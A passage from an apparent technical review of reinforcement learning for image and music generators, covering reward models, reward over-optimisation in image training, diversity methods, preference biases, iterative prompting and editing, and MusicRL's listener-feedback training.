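Unlocking started late and was much faster for familiar objects. Practice with the exact prompt made no measurable difference. When both objects had appeared in training, the model reached 53% after 78,000 images whether or not it had trained on the prompt itself. It seems to have learned partly by practising with particular objects, because if it had simply learned what "left of" means, it should have applied the words equally well to all the objects it could draw. A developer who saw the reward rise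 after the first 26,000 images could easily have concluded that the model was learning spatial relations, when it was still mostly succeeding more often at what it could already do.

There was only one run, and Zhang and Liu don't know why progress stalled after 78,000 images. They leave open whether a longer run would close the gap. An earlier experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that it would close much of the gap. They also trained on 60 types of object and tested on 20 others, and success on spatial relations rose from 26% to 84%. Counting transferred less well to larger numbers. After training on two to four objects, the model drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%.

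### The dispute about reasoning

Researchers have had a similar argument about language models that train on questions with checkable answers. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter original model solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

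A model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by luck, particularly with so many attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the original model's reasoning on the hardest school-level problems it had solved. It had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25. They also found that the original model assigned high probability to the trained model's reasoning, though they checked this on only two problems. They conclude that current training makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrows the range of problems they can solve.

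In their experiments, training on a stronger model's worked solutions instead raised success at every number of attempts. This makes sense because those solutions can contain methods the weaker model would never try, while rewards can only be used to select among the weaker model's own attempts. The result also adds to the suspicion that some of the gains from written critiques in Song and colleagues' experiments came from the larger critic's knowledge.

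ProRL, a 2025 project that trained for longer, reached the opposite conclusion. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), ProRL's training extended what a model could solve on tasks where it had started out poor, notably puzzles with shapes made of letters. *RL Grokking Recipe* also reports that a 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the test problems in a puzzle family called Manufactoria-HAS, even with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in several stages, it solved them all. This is hard to describe as sharpening, although a single family of artificial puzzles doesn't show how common such cases are.

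*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts. Much of the improvement from short training came from formatting answers correctly, while longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

Zhang and Liu argue that the effects described by both sides of the dispute are real, and that an average over a whole benchmark can hide one behind the other. Their results show both in one model after one training run. But they studied only one image model and one algorithm, and a language model can change how much its answers vary in a way that their image model can't. Their results also differ from the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found, since training did not reduce pass@32 for any of the six skills. To make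 such results easier to compare, they recommend reporting $k^*$ for each skill and the number of previously unsolved prompts that the trained model can solve.

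## Images trained on learned taste

To train image generators to make pictures people like, developers use a reward model fitted to people's choices between pictures. An object detector can check whether a picture contains four giraffes, but it can't judge the picture's appeal. Two well-known reward models, ImageReward and PickScore, date from 2023. PickScore's developers trained it on Pick-a-Pic, an open dataset of users' preferences. HPSv3, the third version of the Human Preference Score, followed in 2025.

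ImageReward, PickScore and an earlier version of HPSv3 all started from one of two similar caption-matching models, CLIP or BLIP. They learned from people's choices, much as reward models for text do.

Suppose the prompt asks for a lighthouse keeper reading a letter on a grey morning. One picture shows that, and the other shows a golden sunset. A rater who picks the sunset may have forgotten the prompt or decided that beauty mattered more. The reward model combines the picture's looks and its fit to the prompt in one score, and Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that it is unclear how such models weigh the two when they conflict. VisionReward makes some of this weighting visible by rating lighting, colour, detail and other qualities separately, then combining the ratings with a linear formula.

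Raters also disagree about pictures. In *ExploreNet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) had three people compare images from different models, with ties allowed. On average, a pair of raters gave the same answer 64.4% of the time.

### Scores that differ by hundredths

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang and colleagues trained the image model FLUX.1-dev against two reward models, HPSv2 and UnifiedReward, in separate runs. In both runs the reward kept rising while the pictures got worse. With HPSv2 the colours became oversaturated, and image quality collapsed around step 160. With UnifiedReward the pictures drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

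They blame GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which magnifies tiny differences between nearly equal scores. To fix this, they compare every pair of pictures in a group and use each picture's win rate, the share of its comparisons it wins, as the reward. The table shows a made-up group of four.

| Picture | Score | Advantage from score | Win rate | Advantage from win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
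| A | 0.33 | 1.60 | 100% | 1.34 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.00 | 67% | 0.45 |
| C | 0.29 | −0.53 | 33% | −0.45 |
| D | 0.28 | −1.07 | 0% | −1.34 |

GRPO also divides win rates by their standard deviation, so the advantages from win rates are large too. Wang and colleagues emphasise that win rates are more spread out than scores, but the wider spread can't explain the improvement by itself.

A more convincing explanation is that win rates ignore the size of a lead. If a trick raised picture A's score to 0.50, the win rates would stay the same, but A's advantage calculated from scores would rise to 1.73 and B's would fall to −0.47, so training on scores would discourage B even though it is a good picture.

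The method also uses a different judge, UnifiedReward-Think, which compares two pictures at a time and picks the better one instead of scoring each separately. To separate the effects of the two changes, the researchers also converted UnifiedReward's ordinary scores into win rates. Their own test, UniGenBench, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether pictures contain the details in 600 prompts.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
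|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| UnifiedReward scores as win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.5 | 70.5 |

Converting the scores greatly reduced the dark style in the sample images, but it accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points that the full method gained over UnifiedReward scores on UniGenBench. The new pairwise judge accounts for the rest. Much of the gain came on prompts that required logical reasoning or legible text, so the judge probably detected mistakes that the scoring model did not.

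Comparing pairs takes longer, but not prohibitively so. With eight pictures per prompt, there are 28 comparisons, and the time spent computing rewards rose from 3 to 7 seconds per training step. The method also tolerated some errors. When the researchers reversed 10% of the comparisons at random, the UniGenBench score fell only to 67.9. They consider 10% typical of human disagreement, which seems optimistic. Two raters who each made such errors independently would agree 82% of the time, well above the 64.4% that Li and colleagues measured, although allowing ties lowers agreement.

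A simpler remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried this in *GARDO* while training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw legible text. Image quality on HPSv3, an outside measure, fell from 9.70 to 8.11 with the division and to 8.32 without it, so the division caused little of the damage. However, their reward was an automatic check, and the division may do more harm with a learned reward whose scores are closer together.

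Near-ties may also be poor training material, however developers score them. Li and colleagues generated 16 images per prompt and trained on eight of them. The model learned fastest from the eight with the most varied rewards and slowest from the eight with the least varied.

### A rising score and a worse picture

Oversaturation and darkness are easy to see, but other symptoms take longer to notice. He and colleagues found blurred backgrounds, visual noise and, in a model trained on HPSv2, unnecessary or unwanted details. A model may also draw the same face from the same angle for every user, which is noticeable only when comparing several pictures.

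Because the training reward keeps rising, developers look for damage with measures that the model wasn't trained on, but these can miss it too. Wang and colleagues' HPSv2-trained model made oversaturated pictures, yet it scored higher than the original model on PickScore, ImageReward and LAION's aesthetic predictor, none of which they had used as a reward. Its UniGenBench score for following a requested style fell from 83.9 to 75.2. Reward models trained on similar choices probably share some of the same errors, so a higher score from another reward model is weak evidence that training has gone well.

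GARDO, a method by He and colleagues, looks for disagreement between reward models during training. It ranks each picture within its batch by the training reward and by two other models, ImageReward and the LAION predictor. Suppose the training reward is for legible lettering, and a picture of a shop sign beats 95% of its batch on that but only 20% and 30% on the other two measures. The gap between its training-reward rank and the average of the other two is $0.95 - 0.25 = 0.70$, which suggests that the high reward is misleading. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the pictures with the largest gaps, initially the top 10%.

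The method also replaces the reference model with the current one whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after 100 training steps. The penalty then discourages sudden changes without tying the model permanently to its original behaviour. The table shows results after training on GenEval's object checks. Diversity is the average distance between images for the same prompt, measured with a vision model.

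| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Weak KL penalty on every image, no division | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO reached the full reward with much less damage to image quality, but its HPSv3 score was still slightly below the original model's. Applying the penalty to every image preserved quality better but slowed learning. It can also make new skills harder to learn. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues trained models to draw one to nine objects, then asked for ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time. Training raised this to 9% with a strong penalty on every image, 28% with no penalty and 38% with GARDO.

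These experiments used automatic checks as the reward, but He and colleagues also trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2 and report that GARDO did better than Flow-GRPO on measures left out of training. GARDO can detect an error in the reward only if the two other reward models it relies on, ImageReward and the LAION predictor, don't share it. Both gave higher average scores to Wang and colleagues' oversaturated model.

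### Keeping more than one kind of picture

Even a small difference in reward can eventually remove most of a model's variety. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, divide the possible pictures for a prompt into kinds, such as portraits from the front and portraits in profile. If kind $k$ has share $w_k$ and average reward $\bar r_k$, its share changes during training according to

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k\left(\bar r_k - \sum_j w_j \bar r_j\right).$$

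Kinds with above-average rewards therefore become more common. Suppose front and profile views start out equally common in portraits, and front views score 0.1 higher on average. The ratio of front to profile views then grows by a factor of $e \approx 2.7$ every 10 units of training time, and after 30 units front views make up 95% of the output. This can happen even if raters have only a weak preference and lack the bias towards familiar answers that some researchers suspect in text. The equation leaves out the KL penalty, which would preserve a share of profile views.

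DiverseGRPO groups the images for each prompt by visual similarity and adds a bonus that is larger for images in smaller groups. With $N$ images in total and $n_k$ in the group, the bonus is proportional to $\sqrt{N/n_k}$. If 12 of 16 portraits face the front and four are in profile, this factor is about 1.15 for each front view and 2 for each profile.

DiverseGRPO also constrains the early denoising steps more strongly, then relaxes the constraint later, when the model is refining details. The first third of the steps settle the overall composition and account for about 66% of the variety between images. The usual KL penalty is weakest there because it divides each change by the amount of added noise, which is greatest at the start. In tests with PickScore and HPSv3 as rewards, DiverseGRPO increased diversity by 13–18% at matched quality scores.

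A botched picture that resembles no other forms a group of one and gets the largest bonus, so the quality score has to outweigh the bonus. GARDO avoids this problem by adjusting the advantages of only those pictures with above-average rewards. It multiplies each advantage by the picture's distance from the most similar picture in the group, so near-duplicates get little advantage and bad pictures get nothing for being unusual. In the GenEval experiment, this step raised diversity from 20.0 to 25.0.

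Other remedies target particular kinds of sameness. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes DisCo, which penalises a picture of several people if their faces look too alike.

### Whose taste the model learns

A wider variety of pictures doesn't help if they are all judged by the same narrow standard. According to Guo and colleagues, 89% of the people who compared pictures for HPSv3 were between 18 and 40. To take part, they had to match professional artists' judgements 80% of the time. The developers then kept only the pairs for which confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%.

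These filters usefully remove careless answers, but they also remove pairs on which careful people disagree. Guo and colleagues argue that unconventional tastes would show up in those pairs. The resulting model gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while attractive generated pictures often score between 10 and 15.

Reward models can also learn preferences about the people in a picture. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) cites a finding that LAION's aesthetic predictor systematically scores images of women higher than images of men and LGBTQ+ people. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) reports that people find generated faces more attractive than real ones. Reward training and the original training images may both contribute to this.

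### Requests for ugly pictures

Guo and colleagues tested what happens when a user asks for an unattractive image. They took 300 ordinary captions and had a language model add requests for qualities that raters usually dislike, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a gloomy mood. Image models drew one picture from each original caption and another from its altered version. The reward models then scored both pictures against the altered caption, which only the second was meant to match.

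A large vision-language model labelled which picture fitted better, and its labels agreed well with people's (a kappa of 0.80). HPSv3 gave the better-fitting picture the higher score only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. The figure was 76% for ImageReward and 85% for PickScore, compared with 91% for CLIP and 97% for BLIP. The older reward models started from CLIP or BLIP, so training on preferences probably reduced their accuracy on these requests. HPSv3's failure is much larger, but its cause is less certain because its starting model was not tested.

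In a more controlled test, the researchers edited pictures of happy people to make them look angry, afraid or sad, while trying to keep everything else the same. When the prompt described an angry person, HPSv3 scored the angry version higher only 19% of the time, compared with 96% for BLIP.

HPSv3 also favored clean pictures over real photographs that used effects such as blur or film grain on purpose. Researchers collected 2,928 of these photographs and generated a clean picture of each subject from a prompt that didn't mention the effect. Even when the prompt used for scoring asked for the effect, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average.

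Some image generators had learned similar tendencies. A version of FLUX trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP often drew neutral or cheerful faces when the prompt asked for negative emotions. On a scale from 0 to 1, BLIP's anger rating for this model's "angry" faces was 0.27, compared with 0.51 for FLUX.1-dev. The happiness rating for its happy faces was 0.61, compared with 0.50 for FLUX.1-dev. About 64% of the pictures it drew from the 300 altered captions fitted the request no better than the picture it had drawn from the ordinary caption.

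The effect depends on the training. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on PickScore produced more conventionally attractive pictures than the original model when asked for unattractive ones, but it didn't fail to follow the request significantly more often. Krea, a version of FLUX, followed the altered captions best in the FLUX family, although its developers had trained it on their own taste. Krea started from a less processed version of FLUX, so the comparison doesn't show whether training on a particular team's taste does less harm than training on average taste.

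The usual defence of this tuning is that most people prefer the resulting pictures. Many prompts don't mention lighting, colour or mood, so the model has to choose them, and the majority's taste is a sensible guess. A user who types "a lighthouse" probably doesn't want a blurred one. Most blurred pictures are mistakes, so a reward model that penalises blur will usually be right.

This defence justifies a default, but not ignoring a user who has asked for blur. Guo and colleagues accept that a system may favour general preferences until the user says otherwise. They also show that a system can follow such a request. The output of Google's Nano Banana, which can also produce polished pictures, changed the most when the caption asked for unattractive qualities. Its average HPSv3 score fell by 9.4 points, compared with 3.2 for FLUX.1-dev and 1.1 for the version trained on HPSv2.1.

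Developers can also make pictures that people like better without rewarding taste. Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium only on whether its pictures contained what the prompt asked for, and adjusted the added noise so that each group of images varied in more useful ways. The average HPSv3 score rose from 7.7 to 8.8. Three raters compared the new model with the original and with one trained using ordinary Flow-GRPO, and the new model won 67% of the time, counting ties as half a win.

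## Images revised by repeated prompting and editing

People who dislike a generated picture often change the prompt and try again. If the model's weights are fixed and it handles each prompt separately, only the person can learn from the earlier attempts. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) studied this learning in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* by asking people to reproduce a target image.

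### Learning what to ask for

Each participant had up to 25 minutes to match one of 15 images and had to write at least ten prompts. The final sample, collected in December 2023, had 1,893 people and 18,560 prompts. The researchers randomly assigned people to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote every prompt without their knowledge. To reduce the effect of chance, the researchers generated ten images from each prompt and averaged their similarity to the target, as measured by CLIP.

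People using DALL-E 3 came about 0.19 standard deviations closer to the target than people using DALL-E 2. Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3 to find out why. Switching to the better model with the same prompts accounted for 51% of the gain, and the better prompts that DALL-E 3 users wrote accounted for 48% (the figures are rounded).

Those prompts were 24% longer on average, and the difference grew over successive attempts. Participants didn't know which model they were using, so they must have worked out from the pictures that extra detail helped. But on DALL-E 2, their prompts did no better than the ones DALL-E 2 users had written. The participants had learned what one model could use, rather than how to describe pictures better in general.

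GPT-4's hidden rewriting of users' prompts removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage. GPT-4 often added details or changed the wording, which is unhelpful when the user is trying to match a particular picture.

In 2025 the researchers ran a second experiment with the same models, in which 1,857 people designed logos from short briefs. This time the better model accounted for 93% of the gain, and the 7% from prompts was too small to distinguish from zero. Prompts may have contributed less because people had no target image to show them what an attempt was missing, and a brief for a brewery's logo leaves most decisions open. The judging may also explain the difference, because GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, compared the logos and could have missed improvements that a client would notice.

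*The Image Reconstruction Game* (2026) repeats the matching task with newer systems, using a second model in place of the person. Pairs that included Gemini 3.1 consistently got closer to the target over the conversation. Pairs that included GPT-Image-1.5 barely improved or got worse, so repeated correction can fail even with newer generators.

Part of the difficulty may be that words are a poor way to steer an image model. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025), rewriting the prompt over five attempts brought little improvement. The researchers also tried suggesting two new images per round and having a simulated user pick the one closer to the target. When they trained the suggestions with reinforcement learning, the average improvement was more than twice as large. The simulated user chose images using a similarity measure that the researchers also used for scoring, so real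 people would probably gain less. Still, the model could evidently produce closer matches than people had obtained by typing prompts.

### Edits that build on earlier edits

Image-editing models take a picture and an instruction, so the user can revise an image without starting over. In multi-turn editing, each instruction applies to the latest result. Suppose a user has a picture of a lighthouse keeper and asks for a red coat, then for the gull to be removed, then for a second lamp. If the first edit also alters the keeper's face slightly, the second edit starts from the altered face. Nothing in the process restores the original face, and further small changes can accumulate.

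Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *EdiVal-Agent* on 572 real images, with three instructions for each. The latest version of their benchmark covers 16 editors, the newest from March 2026. The first score uses an object detector and a vision-language model to check whether each edit was made. The second, out of 100, measures how closely the background and the untouched objects resemble the original image. The table shows both scores for six of the editors after one, two and three edits.

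| Editor | All edits so far succeeded | Preservation of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Seedream 4.0 | 76%, 56%, 42% | 93, 88, 86 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 75%, 56%, 40% | 94, 91, 88 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 74%, 54%, 39% | 94, 91, 89 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 73%, 55%, 38% | 81, 78, 76 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 73%, 44%, 23% | 84, 81, 78 |
| FLUX.1-Kontext-dev | 60%, 33%, 17% | 95, 92, 90 |

The success rate falls quickly partly because a single failure counts against every later turn. Seedream 4.0 gets 76% of first edits right. If its edits succeeded independently at that rate, three edits in a row would all succeed 44% of the time, which is close to the actual 42%. Its later edits therefore seem hardly more difficult than its first. The same calculation for Qwen-Image-Edit gives 39%, but its actual rate is only 23%. Even when its first two edits have succeeded, the third succeeds only about half the time.

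Chen and colleagues suspect that Qwen-Image-Edit suffers from exposure bias. Many editors learn from real photographs and clean examples, not from pictures they have already edited. Small flaws in their output then make the next input unlike the images they learned from, and the errors compound. When the researchers combined all three instructions in one prompt, Qwen-Image-Edit did better than it had with separate turns, while Nano Banana did worse. Laban and colleagues' advice for text, to collect the requests and start again, also applies to an editor like Qwen-Image-Edit.

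The preservation score means little by itself, because an editor that returned the image untouched would get a perfect score. FLUX.1-Kontext-dev preserves the most of the six editors but also makes the fewest requested changes. GPT-Image-1 usually makes the requested change but tends to beautify everything else. One edit by GPT-Image-1 raised the images' average HPSv3 score by 2.27 points, whereas one by GPT-Image-1.5 changed it by only 0.22. Someone who saw only the edited picture might prefer the beautified version, even though the user had asked only for a new background.

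The check on whether an edit succeeded agreed with people's judgements 81% of the time, and people agreed with each other 85.5% of the time. To assess preservation, the judge in *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026) compares each result with the image from the previous turn. This would catch a sudden change but could miss a face that changes slightly every turn. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing every result with the original image.

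### Pointing at the fault

The instruction "fix the hand" is ambiguous if the picture has four hands, but a user could point to the one they mean. The prototype in *Enhancing Generative AI Image Refinement with Scribbles and Annotations* (2026) accepts drawn marks, text or both, and GPT-4 or GPT-4o merges the input into one instruction for the image model.

Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, had people mark faults in about 18,000 pictures from Pick-a-Pic, most of them generated by versions of Stable Diffusion. Three people examined each picture and clicked on places that looked implausible, such as a hand with six fingers, or that didn't match the prompt. Each click marked a small disc around that point. They also selected the words in the prompt that the picture had missed or got wrong, and scored the picture from 1 to 5 for plausibility,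 fit to the prompt, beauty and overall quality.

The researchers then trained a model to predict all of this for new pictures. Its scores correlated with people's at 0.69 for plausibility but only about 0.5 for fit to the prompt. It found about a third of the words people had marked, and it was worse at locating mismatches with the prompt than implausible regions. Liang and colleagues suggest people's marks for mismatches were noisy, since it isn't clear where to click when an object is missing. Text2Grad has the same difficulty with omissions in text.

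To repair a picture, the researchers made a mask from the regions predicted to look implausible and had Muse, a Google image model, redraw only the area inside it. They generated several versions and kept the one with the highest predicted plausibility. The paper's examples look better after the repair, but the researchers didn't measure how often it works or whether it introduces new faults.

The researchers measured the effect of using the predictions to choose training data. Muse drew eight pictures for each of 12,564 prompts. The researchers kept the best picture for a prompt if its predicted score passed a threshold, then fine-tuned Muse on these pictures. Six people compared the original and fine-tuned models on 100 new prompts, without knowing which was which. The raters found the fine-tuned model's picture more plausible 52% of the time, less plausible 17% of the time, and about equally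 plausible the rest of the time.

This is a clear improvement, and it carried over to a model built differently from the ones that generated the marked pictures. But the selection used only the predicted plausibility score, so the experiment doesn't show that marking regions or words was worth the extra effort. A predictor trained on scores alone might have chosen equally good pictures. Muse was also trained only on pictures selected from its own output, so the training probably made plausible pictures more frequent without enabling it to generate anything new. The raters judged only plausibility, so the pictures may have become less varied or followed their prompts less closely.

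### Turning critiques into edits

Vision-language models can now write the critique. Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation*, combine an image generator, an editor and a critic without training any of them. The generator produces an image, and the critic compares it with the prompt and writes an instruction for the next version. The critic also decides whether to edit the current image, return to the previous one, start over or stop.

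One prompt was for a lively pink flamingo dancing in a rainforest with its wings spread. The first picture showed a flamingo grazing in a field, so the critic's first instruction was to change the setting to a rainforest. Its next instruction was to make the bird more animated, and the editor produced a cartoon. The critic went back to the previous picture and changed the instruction to spread wings and dancing, which worked.

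An alternative to repeated editing is to generate many images and keep the best. This becomes harder as the number of requirements in a prompt grows, because a single image has to meet all of them. If a prompt has seven requirements and the generator meets each one independently 60% of the time, an image meets all seven only 2.8% of the time, and a set of 16 images has a 37% chance of including one that does. An editor that fixed one fault per round and broke nothing would need at most seven edits. The results from Chen and colleagues show that real editors fall well short of this, but editing doesn't have to be perfect to have an advantage.

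Jaiswal and colleagues gave both approaches the same number of calls to the generator or editor. The table shows how often the final picture met every requirement on the hardest prompts in ConceptMix, a benchmark of prompts that combine several concepts.

| Image model | Calls | Best of separate pictures | One picture revised | Two pictures revised side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 16 | 49.6% | 64.3% | 66.5% |
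| Nano Banana | 12 | 55.4% | 63.6% | 63.7% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 12 | 51.3% | 58.9% | 61.9% |

The gains were much smaller on the simplest prompts. On a separate benchmark, revision helped with spatial relations and counting but made little difference to colours and textures, which the models already handled well. With Qwen-Image, eight successive calls beat 16 separate pictures by 60% to 52% on a sample of the harder prompts.

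The budget doesn't include calls to the critic, however, so revision takes more computation than the comparison suggests. It is also slower, because the edits must be made one after another, while the separate pictures can be generated at the same time.

A different vision-language model from the critic scored the final pictures, which reduces the risk that they improved only by the critic's own standards. People also compared pictures for 150 prompts and preferred the revised ones 58.7% of the time. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the critiques, since the comparison group had neither a critic nor an editor. A useful control would be to ask the editor in each round simply to make the picture match the prompt. In the summarising experiments by Scheurer and colleagues, revision without a critique produced much of the benefit. The choice of critic did make some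 difference here, with success ranging from 66% with the open model Qwen3-VL-32B to 74% with Gemini Pro.

In these tests the picture only had to fit the prompt, so unrequested changes didn't matter unless they broke a requirement. Jaiswal and colleagues also tried a task where such changes do matter, removing the objects in a scene one at a time. Their critic compared the pictures before and after each removal and checked for damage to the rest of the scene. For instance, when the editor removed a ladder but left its shadow, the next instruction also mentioned the shadow. With GPT-Image-1.5 as the editor, people judged every step satisfactory in 43 of 56 scenes, compared with 36 when the editor produced four candidates per step and the same critic chose among them.

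## Music trained on listeners' choices

A program can check whether a music clip fits its description and sounds clean, but a clip that passes both checks can still be dull. In February 2024, Google DeepMind published MusicRL, a version of MusicLM trained on these two checks and on users' choices. Cideron and colleagues call it the first music generation system fine-tuned from human feedback. They also tried to find out what users were responding to in their choices, and this was harder than improving the music.

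### Three rewards

The reward for matching the text uses MuLan, a model that turns descriptions and recordings into lists of numbers. MuLan has learned to produce similar lists for matching descriptions and recordings, so the similarity of the two lists serves as the score. MuLan learned from 10-second clips, but MusicRL generates 30-second clips, so the researchers score three segments and average the results.

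The quality reward predicts how people would rate a clip's sound from 1 to 5. The predictor was trained on ratings of both human-made music and MusicLM's output.

The preference reward is based on choices by users of an experimental Google website, who gave a trophy to one of two clips. The researchers kept only choices by people who had listened to both clips, which left 300,000. They fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to 285,000 of these and held back the rest for testing. The reward model had to start from MusicLM's weights, because one trained from scratch did no better than guessing.

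The researchers trained the generator using REINFORCE, a much older algorithm than GRPO, with a KL penalty. In their version, a second model estimates the expected reward, whereas GRPO would use the group's average. The training data contained only text, including users' prompts and 4 million sentences that a language model had written about popular songs, so the generator learned from scores of its own clips, without any new music.

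### The listening test

Cideron and colleagues trained one model on two automatic rewards, text match and quality, and another on user choices alone. They made a third by training the first further on user choices. This worked better than using all three rewards at once.

To compare the models, the researchers wrote 101 prompts in genres from Gregorian chant to trap. For each pair of models, three raters heard both models' clips for every prompt and scored each clip from 1 to 5. The win rates in the table leave out ties. For example, the model trained on automatic rewards won 65% of its comparisons with MusicLM, tied 22% and lost 13%.

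| Model | Training steps | Wins against MusicLM | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MusicLM | none | – | 3.07 |
| Automatic rewards | 10,000 | 83% | 3.54 |
| User choices | 2,000 | 74% | 3.54 |
| Automatic rewards, then user choices | 10,000 + 1,000 | 87% | 3.82 |

The model trained on both also beat the other two trained models directly, with win rates of 66% against the one trained on automatic rewards and 62% against the one trained on user choices. The user choices therefore added something the automatic rewards lacked.

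It is less clear what the listeners' choices added. The raters were not the people who had given the trophies. Cideron and colleagues selected raters for their English and for more than six years' experience of listening to varied styles, and asked them to consider the match to the prompt, the acoustic quality and the overall appeal. The automatic rewards measure the first two, which gave the model trained on those rewards an advantage. Raters combined all three in one score, so their ratings don't show whether training on user choices made the music more appealing or just made it sound cleaner.

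Training on user choices raised the model's average predicted quality from 3.5 to 4.0, while its text-match score fell from 0.58 to 0.55. The researchers conclude that user feedback particularly improves audio quality. But training on text match alone raised predicted quality slightly more, to 4.1, so any training that steers the model away from its worst clips may produce some of the improvement.

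Cideron and colleagues acknowledge that the raters who evaluated the music differ from the users whose choices trained the model. They had collected users' choices partly because hired raters may come from other countries and listen for other reasons, and then used selected raters for the evaluation. The improvement carried over to these raters, which is encouraging, but the users never compared the old and new models.

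### What predicted users' choices

On the 15,000 choices held back for testing, the reward model picked the clip the user had given a trophy 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers listened to 156 pairs, their preferences also matched the users' 60% of the time, though with so few pairs the true figure could plausibly be from about 52% to 68%. Labellers who compare summaries agree considerably more often.

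The reward model may have had more to learn even though it matched one person's accuracy. Suppose that in every pair, a share $q$ of listeners prefer the more popular clip. Two listeners then agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is 60% when $q$ is about 0.72. A model that always identified the more popular clip would be right 72% of the time, compared with 60% for a listener following their own taste. This is only a rough guide to how much the model could have improved, because $q$ varies between pairs and the researchers' tastes may have differed from the users'.

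Cideron and colleagues divide the possible reasons for a choice into text match, audio quality and "musicality", meaning general pleasantness. They tested the first two. When they removed the prompt from the reward model's input, its accuracy barely changed. Listeners chose the clip with the higher MuLan score, a measure of text match, 51.6% of the time, and the clip with the higher predicted quality 53.3% of the time. The researchers also trained reward models on shorter excerpts, reasoning that a few seconds are enough to judge sound quality. Accuracy fell to 56% with only 3 to 5 seconds of audio.

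The paper's introduction states that these tests show user preferences "strongly correlate with musicality". This goes too far, because the paper never measures musicality and uses the word for whatever remains after accounting for text match and audio quality. Its conclusion that the choices contain information beyond those two is better supported.

Users' choices depend on which clips they were offered. Both clips in a pair came from the same model and the same prompt. If someone asks for a slow waltz and gets two slow waltzes, the choice can't depend much on which clip fits the prompt better. The same user might have cared a great deal about the prompt if one of the clips had been techno. Similarly, the choice can't depend much on quality when the two recordings sound equally clean. As with the datasets that Movva and colleagues studied, people can express a preference only about differences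 that are present.

MuLan and the quality predictor also make mistakes, and these matter more when the real difference between two clips is small. So 51.6% and 53.3% are probably underestimates of how much users cared about text match and quality.

When the reward model was given only 3 to 5 seconds of audio, it still beat guessing by 6 percentage points, compared with 10 for longer excerpts. Most of what it had learned was therefore audible almost immediately, like the choice of instruments, the tempo or the sound of a voice. The 4-point drop suggests that it also used things that take time to develop, such as a melody or the build-up to a chorus, but it may have nothing to do with musical structure, because a longer excerpt also gives the model more chances to detect a glitch.

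One way to narrow this down would be to describe the differences within each pair, such as whether a clip has a singer or a faster beat, and estimate how strongly each difference predicts which clip gets the trophy. Movva and colleagues did this for text. Herremans and Roy (2025) point out in *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* that MusicRL's preference data remain private, so outside researchers can't do the same for music from that system.

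### The same question with public data

Researchers have since released several collections of people's judgements of generated music. *TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained a small reward model on about 17,500 pairs from four of these collections. They include votes from Music Arena, a website where users compare two clips, and ratings by professional musicians. The model correctly predicted 70.9% of choices on pairs it hadn't seen.

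That doesn't necessarily mean TuneJury predicts listeners' choices better than MusicRL's reward model, since the two were tested on different pairs. TuneJury's pairs came from many generators, whose clips should differ more than two clips by the same model do. The researchers also converted the musicians' ratings into pairs only where the ratings clearly differed, and TuneJury got 91% of those right. On the largest source, where crowdworkers compared clips, its accuracy was 67%.

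The prompt mattered as little in TuneJury as it had in MusicRL. A version given only the prompt scored 51.5%, but it could hardly have scored much higher, because both clips in a pair usually share a prompt. A more informative test added the prompt to the audio, which changed the prediction in only 169 of 2,035 test pairs. The version with the prompt was right in 89 of these and the version without it in 80, a difference that chance could easily explain.

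This is only partial confirmation. In one of the four sources, people judged the clips without seeing the prompts, and another was released without them, so TuneJury could learn little about how much the prompt matters. On a separate set of 1,340 Music Arena votes, where users had written or chosen a request, the prompt raised accuracy from 70.1% to 71.9%. Kim and colleagues also point out that detecting pleasant music may be easier for audio models than judging whether music fits a description.

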